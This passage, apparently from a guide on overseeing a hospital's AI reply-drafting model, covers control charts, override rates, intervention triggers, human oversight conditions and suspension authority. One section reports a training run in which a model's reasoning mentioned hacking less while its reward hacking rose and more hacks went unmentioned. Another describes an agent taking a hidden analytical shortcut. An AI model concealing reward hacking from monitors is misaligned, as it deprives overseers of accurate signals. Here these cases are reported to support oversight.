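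Clicking a count should also open the drafts behind it. If the director opens the six Spanish failures, she might find problems the table doesn't show, such as the same badly translated phrase in four of them, or two that a physician graded wrongly.

Each line on a dashboard needs the name of someone who has to respond to it. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing monitoring tools rarely connect their signals to a person accountable for acting on them, and that few studies had tested such tools in realistic conditions. There is therefore little direct evidence about which displays work for AI systems. Most of the useful evidence comes from older hospital statistics.

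### A control chart for missed urgency

The table describes one month. To see whether the system is changing, the physicians can plot each week's rate on a control chart, whose limits show how much the rate would vary by chance alone. *The Use of Control Charts by Lay-people and Hospital decision-makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) cites earlier research finding that tables are better for looking up particular figures and graphs for recognising patterns.

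The centre line is the baseline rate p, here the 2% of all drafts that missed urgency when monitoring began. The usual limits lie three standard deviations on either side of it. For a sample of n drafts, they are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 drafts a week, one standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.63 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore about 3.9%, or 19.4 failures. A week with 14 failures is noise, even though that is 40% more than the average of ten, but 20 failures is a signal that something has probably changed. The lower limit is 0.1%, so a week with no failures is also a signal. A new reader may not be recognising them.

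| True rate of missed-urgency replies | Chance of 20 or more failures in a week | Average wait for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.3% | 6 years |
| 3% | 12% | 8 weeks |
| 4% | 53% | 2 weeks |

The chart catches a doubling quickly and almost never raises a false alarm, but it is slow to catch a smaller rise. Schmidtke and colleagues write that where the limits are set should reflect both the effort of investigating and the harm that could come from not investigating. With limits at two standard deviations, 17 failures would be a signal. The chart would then catch a doubling in a little over a week, on average, and raise a false alarm about every nine months.

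Another option is to keep the wide limits and add a second rule. Analysts commonly treat six points in a row on the same side of the centre line as a sign that the rate has shifted. If the physicians also respond to six weeks in a row above 2%, they will catch a rise to 3% in five to six weeks instead of eight. False alarms will come about every three years instead of every six, and each further rule will add more.

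Reading fewer drafts makes the chart slower to reveal a change. With 300 random drafts a month, the most that one physician could manage in the previous section, the upper limit would be 4.4% and a doubling of the rate would take about three months to show up.

The physicians should fix the baseline and change it only on purpose. If the software recalculates the centre line from the most recent weeks and the rate slowly worsens, the limits will rise with it and no week will look unusual. The formula also assumes that the rate varies only because of sampling. A flu outbreak or a holiday changes what patients write about, which can make the limits too narrow. Analysts can instead base the limits on how much the rate has typically changed from week to week.

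A rate can stay within its control limits and still be unacceptable. The hospital tolerates 100 missed-urgency replies a month, or 1% of all drafts, but the chart's centre line is at 2%. Every point could be "in control" while the system misses twice as many urgent cases as the hospital allows. Investigating the worst week would then be a waste of time, because the fault is in how the system normally runs. The chart therefore needs a separate line for the tolerance.

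Summaries in Making Data Count, NHS England's programme to promote control charts, give each measure two separate coloured icons, one for whether it has changed by more than chance and one for whether it consistently meets its target (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*). Analysts can add a text box with possible explanations and a recommendation.

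### Funnel plots for comparing clinics or groups

A funnel plot applies the same kind of limits to many groups at once. Suppose 12 clinics use the drafting model. The plot shows each clinic as a point, with the number of graded drafts on the horizontal axis and the failure rate on the vertical axis. The limits around the overall rate are wide for clinics with few graded drafts and narrow for clinics with many, so they form a funnel.

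A small clinic with five failures in 100 drafts has a rate of 5%, and a large one with 54 in 1,500 has a rate of 3.6%. If the overall rate is 2%, the upper limit for chance variation is 6.2% for 100 drafts and 3.1% for 1,500, so the small clinic's result could be bad luck but the large clinic's almost certainly isn't. A league table would still put the small clinic at the bottom, because it ranks clinics by rate alone.

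Some clinics fall outside the funnel for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. A surgical clinic gets more messages about wounds than a skin clinic does, so it has more urgent messages for the model to miss. Dividing by urgent messages instead of all messages removes much of that difference. When the samples are very large, the funnel becomes so narrow that even trivial differences fall outside it, so the tolerance is a better guide to which differences matter.

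### How managers read ratings and rankings

Many hospital boards receive charts that don't show how much variation to expect by chance. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined the board papers of 30 randomly chosen English NHS trusts and found that only 88 of the 1,488 charts (6%) gave any indication of this variation. Of the 72 charts with control lines, only six stated where the analysts had set them. A 2021 review of every hospital in England found that a third of the board papers had no control charts, and that most data appeared as comparisons of two dates or as red, amber and green ratings.

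The running example shows how these formats can mislead. Suppose the dashboard turns red whenever more than 2% of the week's drafts miss urgency. If the true rate stays at exactly 2%, the light will be red in about 42% of weeks. After a red week with 14 failures, there is an 87% chance that the next week will have fewer, even if nothing changes. A manager who calls a meeting after each bad week will therefore usually see an improvement, and may come to believe that the meetings work. Comparing two weeks is also unreliable, because the count will differ by three or more failures by chance in over half of such comparisons.

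People don't seem to make this correction on their own. According to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (2022), they tend to focus on the most extreme and most recent points in a chart, whether or not those points are within ordinary variation.

Control lines helped experienced staff read charts in an experiment. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev showed 47 senior staff at one NHS trust, most of them consultants or managers, twelve months of figures on emergency department waits. Of those who saw control lines, 63% correctly identified whether any month was outside the range of chance, compared with 4% of those who saw the same kind of chart without lines. The difference somewhat overstates the benefit of the lines, because the question defined chance as three standard deviations, which nobody could read off a plain chart. Most people without lines reasonably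 answered that they couldn't tell.

With the lines, 68% of staff made the decision the data supported about whether to investigate, compared with 39% without them. But 29% of those who had the lines chose the opposite. In a parallel experiment with 170 students, the lines helped people identify outliers but did not clearly improve their decisions about whether to investigate (56% with the lines, 48% without). Recognising a signal and knowing how to respond to it appear to be partly separate skills.

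Two experiments compared funnel plots with league tables. In a 2004 trial that Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev summarise, board members looked at death rates for several health services. Those who saw league tables wanted to act on more providers than those who saw funnel plots. For one of the three sets of figures, the averages were 4.5 and 1.0. Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison in *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, showing 221 decision-makers in Swedish health care four measures of cancer care. The decision-makers suggested action in 44% of cases with league tables and 21% with funnel plots. With funnel plots, their actions were more often appropriate, but they also more often failed to act when they should have.

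That last result matters for patient safety, where overlooking a failing system can do more harm than an unnecessary check. Going back to league tables would raise more alarms, but mainly by treating chance variation as failure. A funnel plot with two sets of limits might be a better compromise. The hospital would spend two and a half hours grading 50 more drafts from any clinic beyond two standard deviations, and would fully investigate any clinic beyond three.

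There is less evidence that control charts protect patients. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues cite two multicentre randomised trials, one in which control charts reduced hospital infections and another in which they reduced harm from surgery. The infection result may be weaker than this suggests, because Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev describe a 2008 trial, apparently the same one, in which infections fell more on wards that received charts, but the difference was not significant. An outside organisation made the charts in both cited trials, so a hospital that has to make its own might benefit less.

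Making Data Count teaches hospitals to use control charts, with a 90-minute session for board members and a three-hour one for analysts. A 2022 evaluation found that hospitals that had taken the training early used control charts nine times as much as matched hospitals that hadn't. However, hospitals had chosen whether to take part, so the difference may have arisen because keener hospitals signed up. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 15 hospitals that had been slow to adopt the charts. Control charts' share of all charts in board papers rose by 29 percentage points in hospitals that received the training and by 30 points in those still waiting for it.

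They suggest that the practice was already spreading across the NHS, or that the waiting hospitals picked it up from others. The trial was also too small to show whether the training had an effect, since the 95% interval ran from −34 to 52 percentage points. It measured which charts appeared in board papers, so it can't show whether boards made better decisions. Of the 33 trainees who gave feedback, 32 said they intended to change what they did.

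Colour can stay on the dashboard if it marks a real difference. In interviews for *Leveraging Qualitative Insights for Dashboard Development to Address Perinatal Health Inequalities* (2025), one clinical user wanted a gap between ethnic groups shown in red, while another asked for control charts because simple ratings lacked depth. The hospital can satisfy both users by turning a line red only when its rate crosses a control limit or when the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance.

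### Seeing patterns in text

When the chart signals a problem, at least 20 drafts have failed that week, and the physicians need to find out what those drafts have in common. Reading 20 drafts takes an hour. Comparing them with the 480 that passed would take another 24 hours, but software can shorten that part.

The simplest aids highlight similarities and differences between outputs. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gero and colleagues (2024), who explored displays that mark unique words or exact matches across many model outputs. If a dozen of the faulty drafts contain the words "within a few days", such a display makes the repetition obvious.

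Exact matching fails when drafts give the same advice in different words. Kim and colleagues' system, Evalet, uses a language model to pick out the fragments of each output that are relevant to a criterion and label what each fragment does. It then rates each fragment as good or bad and places similar ones together on a map. In their example, a model explains immune cells to a young child by describing them as "shooting their special microscopic guns". Evalet labels this "personification" under the criterion of engagement and "war-related imagery" under age-appropriateness. A cluster of war imagery across many outputs would show that the model relies on it too much. In the hospital, "see how it goes" and "book in for next week" could both appear under "delays care".

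Ten people who build products with language models tried Evalet and a comparison version that gave only an overall score and a justification for each output. With Evalet, they found 48% more cases in which the automated grading was inconsistent or differed from their judgement. They were also more confident that they could fix the problems they found in the outputs. With the comparison version, they often gave up on the automated grading and read the outputs themselves.

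The participants were not doctors, and finding errors in a grader is only part of the overseer's job. Evalet may also be poorly suited to catching missed urgency. A draft that misses urgency is often dangerous because of a sentence it leaves out, and Evalet labels fragments of the text, so it may have nothing to label. It also scores each output by the share of fragments that are good, weighting them all equally, so a draft with nine helpful fragments and one that advises a fatal delay would score 90%.

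DocWrangler is a tool for running a language model over a large set of documents in steps. For example, one step could extract the waiting time that each draft advises, the next could merge "a few days" with "later this week", and a third could summarise the drafts for each waiting time. As they read, users can attach notes to a document or an output, which a language model uses to suggest better instructions.

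*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) reports on ten people who thought aloud while using DocWrangler, and on more than 1,500 recorded sessions from a public version. Some users began with deliberately vague instructions to find out what was in their data. Others turned open-ended questions into categories because the answers were easier to check. A physician could do both, first asking what is notable about how the drafts handle timing, then asking a narrower question such as "Does the draft name a day?" The paper describes these habits but doesn't measure whether people reached correct conclusions.

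Clio, from Anthropic, and Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, use language models to summarise logs of AI use and group similar ones, so that a person can start from a few dozen named groups instead of thousands of transcripts. Clio covers conversations with a chatbot, and Docent covers the longer records that AI agents leave as they work through a task.

These groupings help physicians discover what to count, but they are not measurements. If a tool puts 300 drafts under "delays wound care", that number depends on how a language model sorted them, and the model in the Policy Maps study put many cases under concepts where they did not belong. A single draft with a dangerous dose also won't form a group. When the physicians discover a new fault with these tools, they can define it in the intent statement and count it in the random sample.

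### A metric that improves while the system gets worse

A dashboard can also be wrong because the number on it no longer tracks the fault. Google published an example in October 2026 involving *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Developers can often catch this because the model mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run in which the training process had access to that reasoning, and so put pressure on what the model wrote there.

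In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured hacking only by the words in the model's reasoning would have reported a great success.

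If the 26% roughly reflects the change in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that this pressure caused the drop. The run did not contribute to any released model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems.

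The hospital could create the same problem with its grader model. Suppose the vendor adjusts the drafting model until the grader flags fewer drafts. The new drafts might urge same-day care more often, or they might just avoid the wording that the grader reacts to. In the second case, the grader's flags could fall from 6.5% to 4% of drafts while the true failure rate stayed at 2%, and only the physicians' random sample would show that the drafts hadn't improved. The hospital should therefore never give the vendor the sampled drafts or their grades to train on, and the director should be wary of any improvement that appears only in the grader's figures.

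### What an override rate means

Hospitals with a nurse checking every draft get one more number for free, the *override rate*, or the share of drafts that nurses change before sending. It looks like a measure of the model's quality, but it depends just as much on the nurses. The next table compares three months in the invented hospital:

| | Attentive nurses | Attentive nurses, better model | Tired nurses |
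|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-urgency drafts | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| – that nurses correct | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Sound drafts that nurses change anyway | 490 (5%) | 495 (5%) | 294 (3%) |
| Override rate | 6.5% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Missed-urgency replies that reach patients | 40 | 20 | 140 |

The override rate is lowest in the month when the most patients are harmed. Halving the model's failures barely changes the rate, because nurses mostly override sound drafts, often to change the tone or style. If a hospital set its vendor or its nurses a target of fewer overrides, it would reward them when tired nurses correct fewer drafts.

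A high rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the model has got worse, that a new group of nurses prefers a different style, or that nurses have started correcting faults they used to let through. The heart-sound experiment suggests that the rate can be high even if the nurses haven't noticed the model getting worse.

The rate becomes more useful if nurses record why they made each change. Counting only changes to how soon the patient should be seen tracks missed urgency much more closely than counting all edits. The director should also see this count next to the failure rate in the random sample, which the physicians grade from the model's original drafts. If both fall, the model has probably improved, but if only the timing changes fall, the nurses may have stopped checking for urgency.

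Comparisons between nurses need the same limits as comparisons between clinics. A nurse who changes nine of her 60 drafts has an override rate of 15%. That is more than twice the average but below the 16% upper limit for 60 drafts, so there are no grounds yet to call her fussy.

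## Diagnosing a deviation and deciding what to do

A point outside the control limits shows that something has probably changed, but not what. Suppose the share of draft replies that miss the urgency of a patient's message rises from 2% to 3% at the invented hospital. The drafting model may have got worse, but a broken data export, a stricter grader, a change in what patients write about or an outdated standard could each produce the same rise, and adjusting the model would fix none of those.

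### The order of checks

The overseer should start with quick checks that could make later ones unnecessary. She first checks the data feed by comparing the number of drafts in the log with the number of messages received, then comparing 20 logged drafts with the patients' records. If a software update has started cutting off long drafts as it copies them into the log, the physicians will grade a copy without the closing line "please come in today", even though the patient received it.

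Faulty data can look normal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab that tests AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. One task is to label the leg movements of fruit flies in videos. The lab uses one programming language that counts frames from 0 and another that counts from 1, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. To catch larger mistakes quickly, the lead researcher plots the movements of the left and right legs and checks that they alternate, as they do when a fly walks. A one-frame shift would pass that check, which is why the hospital's overseer should also compare individual drafts with the records.

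Next, she checks the grading, starting with whether the readers now grade the drafts with settled grades more harshly than before. She can also shuffle borderline drafts from before and after the rise, remove the dates and have a physician regrade them all. If a grader model produced the signal, she should find out whether anyone has updated the model.

Then she compares the mix of messages before and after the rise. If the failure rate has risen among messages of the same kind, she checks whether the drafting model has changed. The vendor may have updated it, or someone at the hospital may have edited its instructions. She can distinguish these causes from changes in the patients by replaying old messages through the current system, because the messages stay the same.

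The intent statement comes last, because changing it is the easiest way to make a bad figure look acceptable. The statement does sometimes need to change. If surgeons start sending patients home two days earlier, redness around a wound may call for different advice than it did when the physicians wrote the definition. The medical director should approve any change, and the hospital should report that month's rate under both versions.

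Hospitals have used a similar order to investigate high death rates. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) describes the Pyramid Model of Investigation, which starts with questions about the data and moves up towards the quality of care. The Australian state of Queensland built this model into its monitoring. Mohammed and Stevens also describe how, after the crimes of Harold Shipman, a British GP who murdered patients, analysts found eleven other GPs with death rates roughly comparable to his. The share of patients who died in nursing homes adequately explained the excess.

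Investigations don't usually end in an innocent explanation, though. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts about high death rates that England's hospital regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. The hospitals attributed 14% of the alerts to coding errors alone and 2% to an unusual mix of patients. They found care they could improve in 69%. That figure probably overstates how often the alerts detected bad care, because someone who reads two dozen patients' notes will usually find something to improve, and the study had no comparison group without alerts. In 25% of the cases, hospitals thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

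### When the cases change and the model doesn't

In the next example, the drafting model misses urgency in 1% of its replies to routine messages and 5% of its replies to complex ones. Neither rate changes, but the share of complex messages rises from 25% to 50%:

| | Drafts before | Missed urgency | Drafts after | Missed urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine messages | 7,500 | 75 (1%) | 5,000 | 50 (1%) |
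| Complex messages | 2,500 | 125 (5%) | 5,000 | 250 (5%) |
| All messages | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 | 300 (3%) |

To test for this, the overseer weights the new failure rate for each kind of message by that kind's share of the old mix, then adds the results. Here, 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% is 2%, the same as before, so the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. Statisticians call this *standardisation*. In practice she would have only a sample. If the physicians graded 2,000 drafts after the change and found 50 failures among the 1,000 complex ones, the 95% interval would run from 3.8% to 6.5%. That range is consistent with no change in the model, but also with a modest decline.

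A change in the mix of messages can also hide a fault. If the failure rate on complex messages rose to 9% while their share fell to 12.5%, the overall rate would be 0.875 × 1% + 0.125 × 9%, which is still 2%. The control chart would show no signal, even though the model had become much worse at handling complex messages. The overseer should therefore check the failure rate for each type of message every month, whether or not the chart shows a signal.

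The comparison works only if "complex" keeps the same meaning. Suppose the sorting program starts labelling 2,500 ordinary routine messages as complex. The complex group then has 150 failures in 5,000 drafts, or 3%, and the standardised rate falls to 1.5% although the drafts have not improved.

Mohammed and Stevens traced a similar problem in two English hospitals run by one NHS trust. The hospitals' joint mortality ratio, which is deaths divided by the number a statistical model expects, times 100, rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Plotting the two numbers separately showed that deaths had stayed fairly stable while expected deaths had fallen. At the hospital with the larger rise, staff had been recording fewer secondary diagnoses for each patient, so patients looked healthier on paper than they were. The patients' age, emergency admissions and length of stay gave no sign that they really were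 healthier. Mohammed and Stevens could not say how much of the rise the change in recording explained. Still, plotting the two numbers separately takes a few minutes, and the hospital can do the same with missed-urgency replies and urgent messages.

Even when the mix explains the whole rise, the hospital still has a problem, because the model now misses urgency in 300 drafts a month, up from 200, and the intent statement allows only 100.

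### Interventions from lightest to heaviest

The hospital can choose among several responses:

| Intervention | In the hospital | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct past cases | Search sent replies for the same fault and call those patients | The cause remains |
| Change instructions or thresholds | Tell the model to urge same-day care for any reddening wound | More patients come in needlessly, and other advice may change too |
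| Exclude a group of cases | Nurses write the replies to complex messages | It relies on sorting the messages correctly |
| Return to human handling | Nurses write every reply while the model drafts unseen in the background | About 500 more staff hours a month, if writing takes three minutes longer than checking |
| Suspend | Switch the model off until the hospital approves its return | The same staff hours, and no new drafts for finding the fault |

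Correcting past cases changes the system least, but it is the most urgent step for the patients concerned, so it should go ahead alongside any other step. Excluding a group of cases from the system is often worthwhile. In the case-mix example, having nurses answer the complex messages would remove 250 of the 300 faulty drafts, and the model would still do half of its current work.

The overseer can protect patients before she finishes her diagnosis. In the English mortality system, a typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after the signal, and the regulator typically took another 23 weeks to close the case. A hospital that moved at that pace could send thousands of faulty drafts to its nurses in the meantime.

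Returning to human handling helps only if people do better alone than with the model. When attentive nurses check the model's drafts, 40 of the 1,000 urgent patients (4%) still get the wrong reply. If nurses writing without the model would give the wrong reply to more than 4%, switching it off would harm patients. Few hospitals will know their error rate without the model unless they have measured it.

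### How the costs of errors set the trigger

Waiting for certainty leaves a real fault in place, while acting on every bad week wastes staff time and delays replies. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, M the harm of leaving a real fault alone and F the harm of intervening when nothing is wrong. If the intervention would fix the fault, it does less harm on average than waiting when

pM > (1 − p)F, which gives p > F / (F + M)

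Suppose the medical director thinks that ignoring a real fault for a week is nine times as bad as needlessly taking complex messages away from the model. She should then take them away once the probability of a real fault passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Needlessly suspending the whole system does more harm, because every patient, including the urgent ones, waits longer for a reply. If she thinks a needless suspension is as bad as ignoring a real fault, she should suspend the system only once the probability passes 50%.

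Physicians can turn the weekly count of failures into such a probability. Suppose the true failure rate is 4% in one week out of 50 and 2% in all the others. If they grade 500 drafts and find 17 to 19 failures, there is about a 19% chance that the true rate has doubled. If they find 20 or more, the chance is about 78%. The lower count justifies taking complex messages away from the model, and the higher one would justify suspension if the quick checks of the data and grading found no errors. Acting on a severe error requires much less evidence. If a draft recommends a lethal dose, M could be a thousand times F, and even a 0.1% chance that it will happen again is enough to act on.

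*Application of Variable Life Adjusted Displays (VLAD) on Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset* (Andrianopoulos, Jolley and colleagues, 2012) built tiered triggers of this kind for deaths in 11 Australian hospitals. Its charts had separate limits for a 30%, 50% and 75% rise in the risk of death. With no real change in risk, these limits would raise a false alarm after an average of 264, 834 and 3,118 patients respectively. The 30% limit gives false alarms often enough that it suits a low-effort response, such as checking the data, but not a suspension. The paper did not specify what hospitals should do at each level or check whether the signals reflected real problems with care.

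### Four conditions for effective oversight

A trigger is useless if the overseer can't act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that routinely disregards what they do.
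- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The overseer does not need to know everything about the system.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. An exhausted person may lack it, and so may someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests proper weight.

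On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a hospital can't fairly blame an overseer it gave no means to act. People seem to feel this themselves. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one.

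In the hospital, different people may fail to meet different conditions. The physician who grades the drafts knows the faults well, but she has little causal power if she can only email the vendor. The medical director has the power, but he may not want to find that the tool fails if he promised the board it would save money. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness by the AI that ranks them. They add that people who have to file a report after each override may let doubtful outputs stand.

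Their definition deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. It is therefore better for finding what a role lacks than for certifying that the oversight works.

### What experts do when they get the role

Experts who have enough information and time may still redo the AI's work instead of overseeing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. An AI system had graded 82 test answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check its work, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but the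 answers looked like an exam and brought back "old habits of grading exams".

On reflection, they suggested reading only a targeted sample, such as answers with zero or full marks, or those where harsh grading might have made a student fail. Two groups designed screens with a button only for finishing the whole task, and no option to accept or reject individual tests. The hospital's overseer screen could similarly open on the month's rates instead of the first draft in a queue.

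The instruction to check whether the AI had graded the tests correctly may have encouraged participants to regrade them. Faas and colleagues also analysed what participants did and felt, but not how many errors they found with each approach.

Motivation also becomes a problem over longer periods. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Six tutors described the work as repetitive after six weeks, and all eight did after twelve.

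The tutors also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before exposing students to the results, so the assistant was updated with them only once, in week nine. This was sensible, but one tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors liked two new features, which let them choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with each other, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered.

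The tutors had no agreed standard either. One tutor noticed that they had judged something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone has to decide what the assistant ought to do and take responsibility for that decision. In the hospital, the medical director does this through the intent statement. The hospital can also tell its physicians each month what their grades led to. For example, it could report that 12 of the failures they found led to a new instruction about wounds, and how well the assistant handled the replayed messages with that instruction.

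The study covered eight people on one course, who had the new features for only about three weeks. It did not measure whether their oversight improved the assistant, so although it is good evidence of how such work can feel, it is weaker evidence of what would make it effective.

### What overseers of AI agents can see and control

Agents are harder to oversee than a system that drafts replies, because an agent can reach a correct result by a bad method. In the fruit-fly lab, researchers asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent used one fly with plenty of data to represent the group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. The fly it chose was close to the average, so the result fell within the lab's tolerance, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Counting wrong outputs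 would not have revealed the fault until the agent picked a less typical fly.

Reviewing those steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. An agent's own account of its reasoning is shorter but can be incomplete or wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 people who use agents to write software. They set limits before the agent starts, plan with it, watch it work and review the result. But the code is hard to review, and even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

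Users have more control before an agent starts. They can restrict the files and tools it can reach, cap its spending and require approval for risky steps. They can also specify the method, but the lab's researchers worried that detailed instructions would reveal the solution and make the agent look more capable than it was. A hospital could overestimate an agent in the same way by testing it with careful instructions that a busy nurse wouldn't write.

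Passi and Singh conclude that the builders of the agents they observed focus more on giving users ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, than on helping them understand when to intervene. They did their fieldwork in a lab that was testing agents, so it shows how these faults arise but not how common they are in ordinary work.

### Who can suspend the system

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to redo its work. The hospital similarly needs to decide who can stop its tool, and each candidate has a drawback. The physician overseer sees the evidence first but may lack the authority to stop a tool that every clinic uses. The medical director has that authority but is also responsible for costs and waiting times. The vendor can switch the model off quickly but loses the most by doing so. A committee may not meet for weeks.

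It is probably best to let the physician restrict or suspend the system by herself for up to three days once the written trigger is met. The director must decide within that time whether to continue the suspension, and a restart requires a fresh sample that meets the intent statement. Some suspensions will be unnecessary, but the time limit reduces the disruption they cause. The hospital should also promise not to penalise a physician who followed the trigger and turned out to be wrong.

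Gaube and colleagues divide the power to intervene similarly in their worked examples. Air traffic controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system immediately. In hiring, the compliance officer and the technician who monitors results across groups can each stop the AI, but the hiring manager can only ignore its score for a particular applicant.

The authority to suspend the model is of no practical use if the clinic can't answer 10,000 messages a month without it. The hospital could test this by having nurses write all the replies without drafts for one day every few months. Grading those replies and combining the results from several such days would also show how often nurses miss urgent messages on their own. The director needs to know this before deciding to switch the model off.

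## Training experts and testing whether the training worked

The trigger lets the hospital's physician suspend the drafting model for three days on her own authority. Neither her medical degree nor her years of answering patients' messages show that she can tell a real deviation from an unlucky week. The hospital needs to know what kind of practice would teach her this and how to check whether she has learned it.

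### When practice produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses get hard decisions right. They spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that skill develops only where reliable cues exist and people can learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

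Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met these conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular incidents and identified the cues they relied on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then used these cues to train new nurses.

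Where the conditions are missing, people can become confident without becoming skilled. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A physician who feels certain that the drafts have got worse may be right, but her certainty is poor evidence that they have.

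Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) explain how experience can mislead in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where she applies the lesson. The two settings match in a *kind* environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a *wicked* one. Their example is a New York physician in the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved correct because he was spreading the disease from one patient to the next with his hands.

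Ordinary case review is a wicked learning environment in several ways. The nurse seldom learns what happened to patients who went elsewhere, so she is missing some of the evidence. When she corrects a draft, she can't see whether the original would have caused harm. She reads one clinic's messages but may be asked about the whole hospital. What she has learned about the model may also no longer apply after the vendor updates it.

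Deviations are also rare. A nurse who reads 300 drafts a month reads 18,000 in five years. If the system develops a real fault twice a year, she has had only ten chances to practise noticing one, and nobody may have told her about those she missed. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they believe this is the norm. An earlier review had listed three professions as skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others, and two of them were nurses and physicians. The physician has mainly practised judging wounds, which is a different task from judging rates.

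The hospital can make a kinder learning environment from its own archive. It gives the physician a pack of charts and drafts from one past week, asks whether anything had gone wrong, and tells her the answer immediately. If she reviews 20 packs in an afternoon and half are faulty, she encounters as many deviations as in five years at work. Hogarth and colleagues report encouraging results from a similar method. After watching the outcomes of a random process one after another, people judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. However, this is evidence about probability problems, not chart review. The physician will also learn the right lesson from the packs only if the hospital knows which weeks were sound.

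### Statistical training

A short lesson can change how people reason about chance. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) trained adults and high school students in the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample is likely to resemble the whole more closely. In the full training, which took about 25 minutes, participants read an explanation, watched an experimenter draw samples of different sizes from an urn of red and blue gumballs, and studied three worked examples. All 347 people in the experiment, trained or not, then wrote answers to everyday problems, such as whether to choose a college based on one visit.

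| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Of those, answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the share of answers with good statistical reasoning doubled, from about 23% to 46%. The one-sentence definition made almost no difference, so the training did more than remind people of something they already knew.

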